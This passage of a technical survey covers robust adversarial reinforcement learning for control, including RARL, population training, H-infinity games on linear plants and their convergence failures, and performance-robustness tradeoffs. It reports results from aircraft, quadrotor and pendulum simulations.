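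An example with a single decision shows how the missing penalty matters. Suppose the boat's pilot chooses a correction u and an adversary chooses the current's push v, both between −1 and 1. The pilot's loss is (u + v)². The safe choice is u = 0, which keeps the loss at or below 1. But the two never settle there if they take turns giving their best reply. Against v = 1, the pilot chooses u = −1 and the loss is 0. The adversary then switches to v = −1, which raises the loss to 4. The pilot switches to u = 1, the adversary returns to v = 1, and the cycle repeats.

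If we subtract a penalty of 4v² from the current's payoff, which corresponds to γ = 2, the current's best reply to u is v = u/3, and the pilot's best reply to that is −u/3. Each round shrinks the correction to a third of its previous size, so both players converge to zero, which is a saddle point. The penalty makes the payoff curve downwards in v, which removes the advantage of committing last. Alternating best replies can still fail, however. With a penalty of 1.5v², zero is still a saddle point, but the best replies double in size every round until they reach the limits.

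### Training against a population

The example with no penalty on the current also shows how an agent can overfit to one opponent. After each of its replies, the pilot's loss is 0 against the current it has just trained against, but would be 4 against a new one. Pinto and colleagues kept training their adversary partly because an agent could overfit to a fixed one. But continuing to train the adversary doesn't prevent overfitting if the agent adapts only to the latest version.

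Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, responded by training the agent against several adversaries. If the pilot faces v = 1 and v = −1 equally often, the average cost is u² + 1, which is lowest at the safe choice, u = 0. This helps only if the adversaries differ. If three adversaries each settle on one of the two directions at random, all three choose the same direction a quarter of the time, and the pilot is then no safer than before. With five adversaries, the chance of this is 6 per cent.

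Harmful pushes can differ in far more ways for a robot with many joints, and a small population of adversaries may leave out important pushes. In the quadrotor tests by Hu and colleagues, training against several learned adversaries instead of one helped under constant disturbances but made almost no difference against computed disturbances. GRAD and ISAACS also keep collections of opponents and add new ones as the agent improves.

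### An aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) applies RARL to a simulated 4.9 kg drone with a 2.1-metre wingspan. The drone follows roughly figure-eight paths in steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s with added turbulence. The adversary changes the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments. The limits on the size of these changes, and on how much they can vary from one step to the next, come from flight data.

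This design avoids part of the problem with fixed force limits because the force added by changing a force coefficient varies with airspeed, as it would for a real error in the coefficient. The added force equals the change in the coefficient times the dynamic pressure times the wing area. In sea-level air, a change of 0.01 adds 1.8 newtons at the drone's normal airspeed of 21 m/s and a quarter as much at half that speed.

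Marquis and colleagues compared policies trained against the adversary with policies trained on random changes within the same limits. They trained four policies for each configuration and tested each in 1,000 simulated flights. The table gives the averages over the four policies.

| Training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
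| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

The adversarially trained policies were the worst after 100 iterations, probably because they had not yet converged, but the best on every measure after 500. The difference was clearest in the maximum error, where all four had a lower average maximum than any of the eight policies trained on random changes. Adversarial training used about twice as much simulation, since both players need runs. But longer training did not reduce the path errors of the randomly trained policies, so the extra simulation is unlikely to explain the result by itself.

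The test adversary had trained against a separate controller designed from a model of the aircraft. This made the comparison fair, but the table therefore does not show how well any learned policy would perform against its own worst-case adversary.

In another test, a policy trained for 1,000 iterations had a mean path error of 2.77 metres under adversarial changes, compared with 5.96 metres for the model-based controller. Under random changes, the errors were 2.29 and 4.98 metres. Marquis and colleagues caution that these results depend on their formulation and tuning, and they have not yet tested the policy in flight.

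In an example flight, the adversary kept the coefficients near their limits most of the time. Marquis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for large changes. By contrast, the worst current in the H-infinity game for the boat weakens as the boat approaches its mark.

### Holding the adversary back

An adversary without a price can also make training less useful. If it knocks a walking robot over at the start of every run, the agent sees mostly falls and learns little about walking. Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, addresses this by changing the adversary's reward to

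r_adversary = −(r_agent + R(s)),

where R(s) is never negative and grows as the robot approaches failure, for instance when its torso is too low. The adversary therefore loses reward whenever the robot is in danger. The two rewards no longer sum to zero, so even an exact equilibrium of this game would not generally give the agent's worst-case return under the permitted forces.

RACER also changes how the agent estimates values. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating an action. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. RACER adds a small penalty on the disagreement.

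To test each trained agent, they froze it and trained an adversary against it. The table shows average returns over five random seeds for RACER, RARL and QARL, a variant of RARL that makes the adversary more rational as training goes on. The SAC agents faced no adversary, so their scores are only a reference.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
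| SAC, not attacked | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average under attack on every task, but five seeds are too few to show that it is better. Its advantage over RARL on Walker-Run is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and its advantage over the next-best method on each of the other tasks is less than one standard error. The results also depend on the size of the penalty on disagreement. The chosen value gave the best results of those tried on the same four tasks, and on Walker-Run a penalty ten times larger did slightly worse than no penalty.

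The differences between RARL and QARL are also small. Two other successors scored lower than RARL on all four tasks, but their scores are not directly comparable with RARL's because their adversaries acted through the agent's own controls instead of applying separate forces.

### RARL and domain randomisation in a common benchmark

Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests RARL alongside domain randomisation, which draws new values for physical parameters such as gravity or motor strength at the start of each training run. It scales scores so that 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong reference policy.

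On average, the robust methods led standard methods by 10.3 points under the smallest changes to the environment and by 5.1 points under the largest. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the smallest changes included raising or lowering gravity by 10 per cent, and the largest included raising or lowering it by 40 per cent.

As a group, RARL and domain randomisation scored 6.6 points higher than the same learning algorithms without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 to 9.6. Online methods that change the learning process, including those trained on false observations, gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms. The intervals for the two groups overlap widely, and the 6.6-point figure does not separate the contributions of RARL and domain randomisation.

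When Chen and colleagues varied one source of error at a time on Hopper, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics. Its advantage may not come from randomising the parameters directly instead of treating model errors as forces, because the learning algorithms also differed. The benchmark's versions of RARL use PPO or TRPO rather than SAC. The randomised agent had also trained with motor strengths up to 10 per cent above or below normal, and the test changed motor strength, among other things.

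Combined errors remain difficult even for the strongest methods. Chen and colleagues tested Hopper with changes in friction, mass and motor strength, together with pushes, noisy motors and delayed commands. The strongest online method, ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty, fell below half its normal score. With no other errors, delays of only 8 to 16 milliseconds reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that corrects its balance too late falls over.

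## Adversarial training tested on linear systems with known solutions

Nobody knows the best robust policy for a walking robot, so test scores cannot show how far RARL falls short of it. On a linear plant with a quadratic payoff, as in the F-16 tests, RARL can be compared exactly with the known solution. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) ran RARL's alternating scheme on such plants in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that it can make a stable system unstable, even when both players use exact gradients.

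### A stable controller that fails

Their simplest example has one state variable,

x⁺ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

and the payoff is the sum over all steps of x² + u² − 2.0736w², so γ = 1.44. Let the controller use u = kx and the adversary w = −lx. (Zhang and colleagues write u = −Kx, so their K is −k.) The state is then multiplied at every step by

m = 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15l,

and the system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1. The Riccati equation gives the equilibrium k = 5.50 and l = 0.88, with m = 0.36.

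Training starts from k = 4.6 and l = 0. Without a disturbance, m is 0.63, so the plant is stable. The adversary then improves l while the controller stays fixed. It follows the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the state's correlation matrix. The table shows this phase with a step size of 0.05.

| Update | Adversary's l | Multiplier m | Payoff from x = 1 |
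|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 45.9 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.85 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.92 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 1.07 | infinite |

The system becomes unstable at the sixth update, when l passes 2.47. Smaller steps only delay the instability. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ and reported that l still moved directly toward the unstable region.

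The cause is the controller's gain, k = 4.6. It makes the gain from w to the output (x, u) equal to 0.15√(1 + 4.6²)/(1 − 0.63), or 1.91, which is above 1.44. Once the state has settled, a steady push of size 1 produces 3.64 in output energy per step, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.07. The adversary can therefore raise its payoff without limit by pushing for longer, so it has no best reply for its updates to converge to.

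Without a disturbance, the plant is stable for any k between 3.78 and 8.22, but the gain stays below 1.44 only for k between 4.95 and 6.66. Zhang and colleagues call this stricter property robust stability. For a general linear plant, it requires the Riccati equation for the fixed controller to have a solution P ≥ 0 with γ²I − DᵀPD > 0, where D is the matrix through which the disturbance enters.

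### A good start can still go wrong

The second example starts from k = 6.6, where the gain is 1.37, which meets the bound. The adversary now has a best reply, l = −2.56, and finds it within 100 updates. l is negative because the strong control pushes the state past zero at every step, and the adversary does the most harm by adding to this overshoot.

Problems arise when the adversary stays fixed while the controller improves. The adversary's rule incurs a penalty of 13.6x² at every step, so the payoff per step, which the controller minimizes, is (1 + k² − 13.6)x². This is negative for k below 3.55, so the controller gains by letting the state grow. Its updates lower k from 6.6, past the equilibrium at 5.50, to 2.92, where the system becomes unstable. This takes about 70 updates with a step size of 0.005.

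Like the boat's pilot who turned off the engine, the controller is exploiting an opponent that cannot respond.

### Training in two loops

Zhang and colleagues' repair changes both the starting point and the order of the updates:

1. Start from a controller whose gain is already below γ.
2. With the controller fixed, train the adversary until it reaches its best reply.
3. Take one small natural-gradient step with the controller against that reply.
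4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

They prove that if the step size in step 3 is at most 1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖), every later controller also has a gain below γ, and the controllers converge to the equilibrium. Here R is the weight on the control and

P̃ = P + PD(γ²I − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀP,

with P taken from the starting controller. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N outer steps. The inner loop is faster, because each step reduces the adversary's error by at least a constant factor.

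In the example, the largest permitted step size from k = 6.6 is 0.018. The first two outer steps then reduce k to 5.78 and 5.66, and k approaches 5.50. The worst-case payoff from x = 1 falls from 54.1 to 35.0 after the first step and 34.3 after the second, and approaches 34.0.

A designer who has only the controller k = 4.6 must first reduce its gain. Zhang and colleagues measure the gain at two nearby values of k, then move k in the direction that lowers the gain. With their step size, about 55 such updates bring the gain below 1.44. After that, even simple alternation, with one update for each player in turn, converged in their simulation.

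This preparation already produces a controller with the required gain bound. Training against the adversary then lowers the worst-case payoff within that bound, but the gain still has to be measured some other way.

In the simulations, the starting point often seemed to matter more than the double loop. When the starting point met the bound, simultaneous updates also worked, but some schemes with several adversary updates per controller update still failed. The convergence theorem covers only the double loop.

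### Keeping the bound without enforcing it

The controllers stay within the gain bound even though the algorithm never checks the bound or projects them back inside it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) call this property implicit regularization in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, and prove it for two of the three policy-gradient methods they study.

The ordinary LQ regulator needs no such result because its cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so any method that keeps lowering the cost keeps the controller stable. In the game, the worst-case payoff can remain finite at the edge of the permitted set. At k = 4.95, where the gain reaches 1.44, the payoff from x = 1 is 48.4, compared with 54.1 at k = 6.6. A large step could therefore lower the payoff and still leave the set.

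In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why the direction of the step matters. An ordinary gradient step lowers the average of x₀ᵀPx₀ over the starting states but may still increase P in some directions. A natural-gradient step of the permitted size does not increase P in any direction. The bound requires γ²I − DᵀPD > 0, so a smaller P cannot reduce the margin. The Gauss–Newton method, which also rescales the step by the curvature of the payoff, has the same property. With a step size of 1/2, it is the nested form of policy iteration.

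The property keeps the gain below the chosen γ, but the gain can still rise after reaching its lowest value. In the example, it falls from 1.37 to 0.98 after the first outer step and then rises to 1.08 at the equilibrium.

### Learning from simulated runs

The results so far assume exact gradients. The 2021 paper estimates them from simulated runs of a fixed length. The program makes a small random change to the controller, measures the total payoff, and averages over many such changes. It does not need the plant's matrices, but it must be able to apply the adversary's disturbances, as in the first methods for the F-16.

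Sampling errors can push a controller out of the permitted set, but Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough runs per step, all the controllers stay inside it with high probability. The runs needed in the inner loop to bring the adversary's payoff within ε of its best grow roughly as 1/ε². In the outer loop, where ε bounds the average squared size of the natural gradient, they grow roughly as 1/ε⁵. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many runs in the inner loop and 100,000 times as many in the outer loop. The outer-loop figure excludes the runs needed to train the adversary against each altered controller.

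Their test plant had three state variables and ran for five steps, so the controller had 45 adjustable numbers. The simulations used a batch size of 1,000,000 for each inner gradient estimate and 500,000 for each outer one. In one set of tests, the adversary learned from samples while the controller used exact gradients, and another set did the reverse. The paper reports no test in which both learned from samples. The Q-learner for the F-16 needed far less data because it fitted a quadratic function directly, but that calculation assumed exact measurements.

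The paper also tested three alternating schemes, including one that gave the adversary a step size 1,000 times the controller's. All three diverged, but the starting controller did not meet the gain bound, so these failures do not show that the order of the updates caused the divergence.

The same method solves a problem without an adversary. Risk-sensitive control gives extra weight to bad runs by minimising

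(2/θ) log E[exp(θ × cost / 2)],

where the plant is subject to Gaussian noise and θ > 0 sets the extra weight. If the noise has unit variance, the probability density of a noise sequence is proportional to exp(−energy/2). The sequence that contributes most to the expectation therefore maximises the cost minus 1/θ times its energy. This is the disturbance player's problem with γ² = 1/θ, and the two problems have the same optimal controller. Zhang and colleagues use the game because sampling the logarithm directly gives biased gradients that are hard to correct.

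### Several separate model errors

The small-gain theorem treats the error in a model as one unknown system that can mix all its inputs. Real errors often have more structure. For example, if two motors each respond imperfectly to their own commands, the error in one does not depend on the command to the other. A design that ignores this structure also protects against errors that cannot occur.

μ-synthesis takes the structure into account. The designer multiplies the signal entering each error by a weight and divides the signal leaving it by the same weight. For linear errors this changes nothing in the real system, but it changes the gain that the small-gain theorem uses. The usual method, D–K iteration, alternates between finding the best controller K for fixed weights D and the best weights for a fixed controller. (This D is unrelated to the disturbance matrix.)

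In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) carry out both steps without a model. For the controller step, they measure the current gain, set γ slightly above it and run the double loop. The resulting controller usually has a lower gain, so they lower γ and repeat. On the scalar plant above, starting from γ = 1.44 with no added margin, the procedure gives successive gains of 1.08, 0.99 and 0.95, approaching the optimal level γ* = 0.91.

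The margin matters because the gain measured over finite-length runs is usually too low. If γ falls below the true gain, the double loop starts outside the permitted set and can fail as in the first example. Keivan and colleagues tuned such margins by hand, adding 0.1 to the first estimate and 0.005 to later ones.

The method was tested on two masses joined by a spring, with an uncertainty of 25 per cent in each input. After five rounds, the bound was within 2 per cent of the one from ordinary D–K iteration with a known model. This took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, much longer than the model-based method. The procedure has no convergence proof, and if it underestimates the gain, the resulting bound may not hold.

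### The reviewers' objections

One NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked why a designer who knows the plant would not use classical robust control. Another regretted that the analysis covers only controllers that read the full state. A third objected that the guaranteed convergence is slow and that the faster Gauss–Newton method cannot run without a model. Keivan and colleagues later used least-squares policy iteration, which they describe as the model-free counterpart of Gauss–Newton.

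The paper partly addresses the question of linearity. It allows the disturbance to be a nonlinear function of the state, so the disturbance can represent the error from linearising a plant. But this error may be small enough for the small-gain theorem to apply only near the operating point.

The fourth reviewer thought the robust stability condition made the analysis too easy and wanted assumptions about the plant's matrices instead. According to the reviewer's later comment, Zhang and colleagues replied that their underlying assumption about the game was weaker than such conditions and cited a book chapter, but the reviewer could not find the argument there. The scalar example supports keeping a condition on the controller, because on the same plant the adversary has a best reply to k = 6.6 but none to k = 4.6. An assumption about the plant alone therefore cannot guarantee that the inner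 loop has a solution.

Two of the four reviewers also questioned the paper's novelty. In the meta-review, NeurIPS judged that identifying RARL's instabilities and addressing them in the linear case was enough for acceptance.

### From linear plants to neural policies

The failure can also occur with neural policies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, a 2022 AAAI paper, notes that when a system is hard to stabilise, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Such an adversary can destabilise the system, bias the training data and even make the policy less robust. Limiting the adversary's force keeps the return of a finite run finite but does not rule out these problems.

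The convergence theorem does not apply to these policies. It relies on a quadratic value function, whose matrix P shows whether a controller meets the bound. It also assumes that the inner loop finds the adversary's best reply, but tests of the gameplay filter showed that a neural adversary can miss it. Switching to natural gradient updates would not make the theorem apply, since RARL already uses TRPO, which approximately follows the natural gradient.

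Designers can still use this order of training, first making the policy withstand a weak adversary and then letting the adversary adapt to the current policy before each small policy update. But for a neural policy, this is a rule of thumb that needs testing.

The 2021 paper lists nonlinear plants and controllers with incomplete measurements among its open problems. A controller with incomplete measurements may need memory, so searching over fixed feedback gains may not be enough. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the link with risk-sensitive control to study the convergence of methods that also learn a value function, but it too covers only the linear-quadratic case. The critic-free method that Wu, Zhu and Su published in 2026 likewise assumes a linear plant and a controller that reads the full state.

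## How strong to make the adversary, and what it costs in ordinary conditions

A robust controller gives up some performance in ordinary conditions to guard against disturbances that may never occur. For a linear plant, a designer can calculate this loss. Designers of learned controllers usually have to choose the adversary's strength without such a calculation, and they have tried setting it with force limits, penalties, constraints and ratios.

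### The boat in random currents

Suppose the boat meets a random current, white noise of unit strength, instead of a hostile one. Under the rule u = −Px, the average of x² settles at 1/(2P). Since u² = P²x², the average of the running cost x² + u² is

(1 + P²)/(2P) = (P + 1/P)/2.

This is lowest at P = 1, the LQ regulator. The table sets it beside the worst-case gain of the same four designs.

| Level γ | Feedback gain P | Worst-case gain | Average cost in white noise |
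|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1.414 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.323 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.083 | 1.41 |
| 1.01 | 7.12 | 1.010 | 3.63 |

Moving from the regulator to γ = 2 lowers the worst-case gain by 6 per cent and raises the average cost by 1 per cent. Moving from γ = 1.1 to 1.01 lowers the gain by 7 per cent but multiplies the average cost by 2.6.

Modest robustness adds little to the average cost because the average cost is flat around its minimum. A small increase in P above 1 reduces the worst-case gain in proportion to the increase, but raises the average cost only in proportion to its square. For large γ, the extra cost is about 1/(8γ⁴). As γ approaches the optimal level, P grows without limit and the average cost grows with it.

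### Which plants are expensive to protect

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, bound this extra cost for general linear plants in discrete time. Their plant meets random noise w and an adversary's push δ together:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w + δ.

The adversary sees the state, the control and the current noise before it acts, and its average energy per step can be at most ε. The best controller is an H-infinity controller for some level γ, and bisection finds the γ that matches ε.

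For the boat with one engine adjustment per time unit and noise of variance 1, the γ = 2 design is the best against an adversary with a budget of ε = 0.76. In ordinary conditions, with noise alone, its average cost is 1.67, which is 3 per cent higher than the LQ regulator's 1.62. In the worst case, with the adversary added, its average cost is 6.16, which is 5 per cent lower than the regulator's 6.49. If the noise were stronger and the budget stayed the same, the best γ would be higher, because the adversary would contribute a smaller part of the total disturbance. The LQ regulator is the same for any noise level.

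Lee and colleagues prove that the extra cost in ordinary conditions is at most of order σ²/(γ⁴ν) and at least of order σ²η²/γ⁴, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Here ν is the square of the distance that one unit of control energy can move the state in the hardest direction, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move the plant while the LQ regulator is running. Robustness therefore adds little cost when the control can easily push the plant in every direction, but a lot when disturbances can push it far in some direction.

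They illustrate the first effect with a plant that has a position and a velocity. The control changes the velocity, and at every step the position changes by ρ times the velocity, so the control has little influence on the position when ρ is small. Over two steps, ν is 0.49 for ρ = 1.2 and only 0.044 for ρ = 0.3. In the experiment, the gap in cost between the robust controller and the regulator shrank steadily as ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2.

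Both bounds fall with the fourth power of γ, as the boat's extra cost does, but neither covers the smallest values of γ, where the extra cost is highest. The upper bound holds only when γ exceeds the optimal level by a margin that depends on the plant, and the lower bound only when γ is at least the regulator's own worst-case gain. For the boat in continuous time, that gain is 1.414, and the H-infinity design at γ = 1.414 has an average cost only 6 per cent above the minimum.

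When the pilot adjusts the engine continuously, the average cost in noise grows without limit as γ approaches γ*, but this does not happen for every plant. If the pilot can adjust the engine only once per time unit, the feedback gain at γ* is only 1, and the average cost is 2.00, 24 per cent above the regulator's.

Lee and colleagues also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. The H2 controller did best in pure noise, with their controller close behind. Their controller did best against the adversary it was designed for and when the noise had a slowly varying mean. The slowly varying mean is the more useful test because neither controller was designed for it.

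### How an unpriced adversary spoils training

In a linear-quadratic game with no penalty or limit on the disturbance, the payoff is infinite against every controller, so a learner cannot use the return to tell a good controller from a bad one.

A force limit removes this problem in finite runs, but training can still produce a poor policy if the limit is too high. If the adversary can choose currents up to 1.2 against a boat with a top speed of 1, the pilot can at best lose ground slowly, so training rewards running the engine flat out, which works poorly in still water. With a limit of 0.5, the pilot can hold the boat near its mark, and different policies get clearly different returns.

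A penalty on the adversary's strength discourages it from using full strength when the damage is small. If the controller's power is limited, though, the penalty does not always prevent a contest the controller cannot win. At γ = 2, a current of 1.2 subtracts 5.76 per time unit from the adversary's payoff, while the engine's effort adds only 1. But the squared distance from the mark keeps growing, and after about 19 time units the adversary's total gain matches its total penalty. Longer runs may therefore need both a penalty and a limit on the adversary's strength.

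Strong disturbances can also make learning harder. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out that an unregulated adversary can keep raising its objective by making the disturbance larger, and that large disturbances can dominate the updates. Even random disturbances can be too strong to learn from. In the quadrotor experiments of *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, four standard methods failed to learn reasonable policies under severe disturbances, so they were trained only in light wind.

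### Limits, mixtures and constraints

RARL sets the adversary's strength with a force limit, which has a clear physical meaning but depends on the robot and on where the force acts. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead lets the adversary interfere with the agent's actions, with its strength set by a number α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, the robot carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's.

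If the boat's thrust ranges from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1, the noisy version reduces the thrust the agent can guarantee from 1 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The probabilistic version gives the adversary full control on one step in ten, on average. Tessler and colleagues compare the noisy version to a change in the robot's mass and the probabilistic version to a sudden push. In both, the adversary can act only through the motors, so the method may miss disturbances that enter the plant elsewhere.

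The probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that chooses a fixed action in each state, while the noisy version may require random actions. In tests on Hopper with changed masses, the probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear relation between α and performance, which made α harder to tune.

Another approach constrains the effect of the disturbance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* applies the dissipation condition from H-infinity control to Markov decision processes and constrains both the agent and the adversary. In the boat example, this condition limits how fast the stored quantity Px² can grow for a given disturbance. The paper reports better robustness in simulation. It also reports that a policy trained in simulation flew a real quadcopter without further training and outperformed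 a PID controller, a standard design that responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

Long, Yu and colleagues applied H-infinity ideas to four-legged robots in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024). An H-infinity constraint bounds the ratio of cost to disturbance energy rather than the force, so it allows a stronger push to cause a proportionally larger error. According to *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, their method solves two separate constrained optimisation problems with techniques from PPO. As with the dissipation constraint, meeting this constraint on training runs does not guarantee that it holds for disturbances absent from those runs.

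Schott and colleagues vary the attack so that a chosen share p of the threatened return stays within reach. If Q₀ is the best return available from the current state and action without an attack, and Q₁ the best return under the strongest permitted attack, an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least

Q₁ + p(Q₀ − Q₁).

The share p also roughly determines how much ordinary performance the agent should give up to do better in the worst case. The agent should switch to a safer action if the worst-case gain exceeds p/(1 − p) times the loss in ordinary conditions. This threshold is 1.5 times the loss when p = 0.6 and about 0.43 times the loss when p = 0.3.

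If the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, no action is safer than another, and the best policy is the same as without attacks, so the designer still has to choose a sensible maximum attack. In practice, nobody knows the best adapted agent, so the program estimates the preserved return with a neural network and a slowly updated copy of the current agent. On the HalfCheetah robot, p = 0.6 gave the best results. The experiments covered only attacks on observations and used three random seeds per setting.

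### A quadrotor with an adjustable price

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* restores the price from the H-infinity game. The running payoff is

c(x, u) − γ²|w|²,

where w is a force on the quadrotor along three axes. The cost c adds the squared errors in position and velocity, the squared tilt and yaw angles, a constant for each step and a penalty for losing the target. The program estimates the total payoff J as it trains and adjusts the level by

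γ ← γ + (step size) × J.

γ rises when J is positive, which penalizes the disturbance more heavily, and falls when J is negative, which makes the adversary stronger. The designer therefore does not have to choose a final γ in advance.

The learner, RDDPG, builds on TD3, a two-critic successor to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). These methods train a policy that always gives the same action in the same state. In tests on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor, the wind varied randomly up to a set maximum. The table gives the average total cost over 500 runs along one of the three test paths, and the average ratio of cost to squared disturbance, which the paper calls the H-infinity norm. Lower is better for both.

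| Maximum wind (m/s) | RDDPG cost | DDPG cost | RDDPG ratio | DDPG ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.20 | −7.63 | 247 | 7,874 |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.41 | 74 | 186 |
| 15 | −8.49 | −5.95 | 59 | 75 |
| 20 | −5.04 | 0.18 | 140 | 77 |

RDDPG had the lowest total cost of the five methods in every wind and on every path, but it followed the target less accurately than DDPG in light wind. With a maximum wind speed of 5 m/s, its average position error was 0.16 to 0.17 metres on the three paths, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for DDPG. With a maximum of 20 m/s, RDDPG was more accurate, with errors of 0.21 to 0.22 metres compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for DDPG. The paper suggests that DDPG achieved its accuracy in light wind with large tilts and oscillations, which made it vulnerable to strong wind.

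The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The other methods trained with random disturbances of up to 5 m/s, while RDDPG trained against a learned adversary, and no test included an adversary without a penalty. The experiment was also entirely in simulation.

### CoDRA and the cost-to-disturbance ratio

The same researchers, Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee, later removed the explicit price. Their 2026 method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), uses the objective

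J₁/J₂ = E[Σ βᵏ c] / E[Σ βᵏ |w|²],

where both sums run over the steps k. The controller tries to lower this ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. To make training more stable, Lee and Lee take the logarithm. The controller then follows the gradient of J₁ divided by J₁, and the adversary follows

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂.

The adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost J₁ grows by a larger percentage than the disturbance energy J₂. Multiplying the adversary's gradient by J₁ gives ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂, which is the gradient of the penalized payoff J₁ − γ²J₂ with γ² fixed at the current ratio J₁/J₂. The method therefore still penalizes disturbance energy, but it recalculates the penalty weight during training. The penalty doesn't change the controller's direction of improvement, so the controller benefits only from meeting different disturbances.

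As with the H-infinity bound, a ratio is a poor objective when the plant does not start from rest. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs some cost without any disturbance, so the adversary could make the ratio large by applying almost none. The CoDRA program adds 1 to each denominator to keep the updates stable. When the estimates are positive, this amounts to using (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1), which also removes the adversary's reward for a vanishingly small disturbance.

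Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated carts, one balancing a single pole and the other a two-link pendulum. They trained 20 controllers with each method for 100,000 steps. They then removed the adversary and tested the controllers under a constant sideways force or with changed masses. The table gives average discounted costs for the single pole, where a fall does not end the run.

| Method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
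|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| DDPG with random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Probabilistic action-robust | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Noisy action-robust | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

With no force applied, CoDRA's average cost was about three times that of DDPG and RARL, but results varied so much between seeds that its difference from the best method was not statistically significant. RARL limits the adversary's force but does not penalize its use. It did well here, so training can succeed on at least some tasks without such a penalty.

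The two-link pendulum is harder to balance, and a fall ends the run with a penalty. With no force applied, CoDRA's average cost was 0.08, about one thirtieth of DDPG's. Under a constant force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the next best. The pendulum fell in 8 per cent of CoDRA's runs at that force, and in 54 to 100 per cent of runs with the other methods in the main comparison. Under a force of 6, outside the adversary's training range of 5, CoDRA still had the lowest cost, but the pendulum fell in 78 per cent of its runs.

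CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper link, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action-robust method. Its average over the nine combinations was 0.89, compared with 1.28 for DDPG trained with random forces, but this difference is too small to be statistically clear. The evidence for CoDRA is therefore strong for moderate forces on one difficult task but much weaker for changed masses.

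### Why a measured ratio is not γ

γ bounds the gain over every disturbance of finite energy, but a ratio measured against one disturbance or one trained adversary describes only that case. If the plant starts from rest and the costs are the same and undiscounted, the ratio is a lower bound on the square of the worst-case gain.

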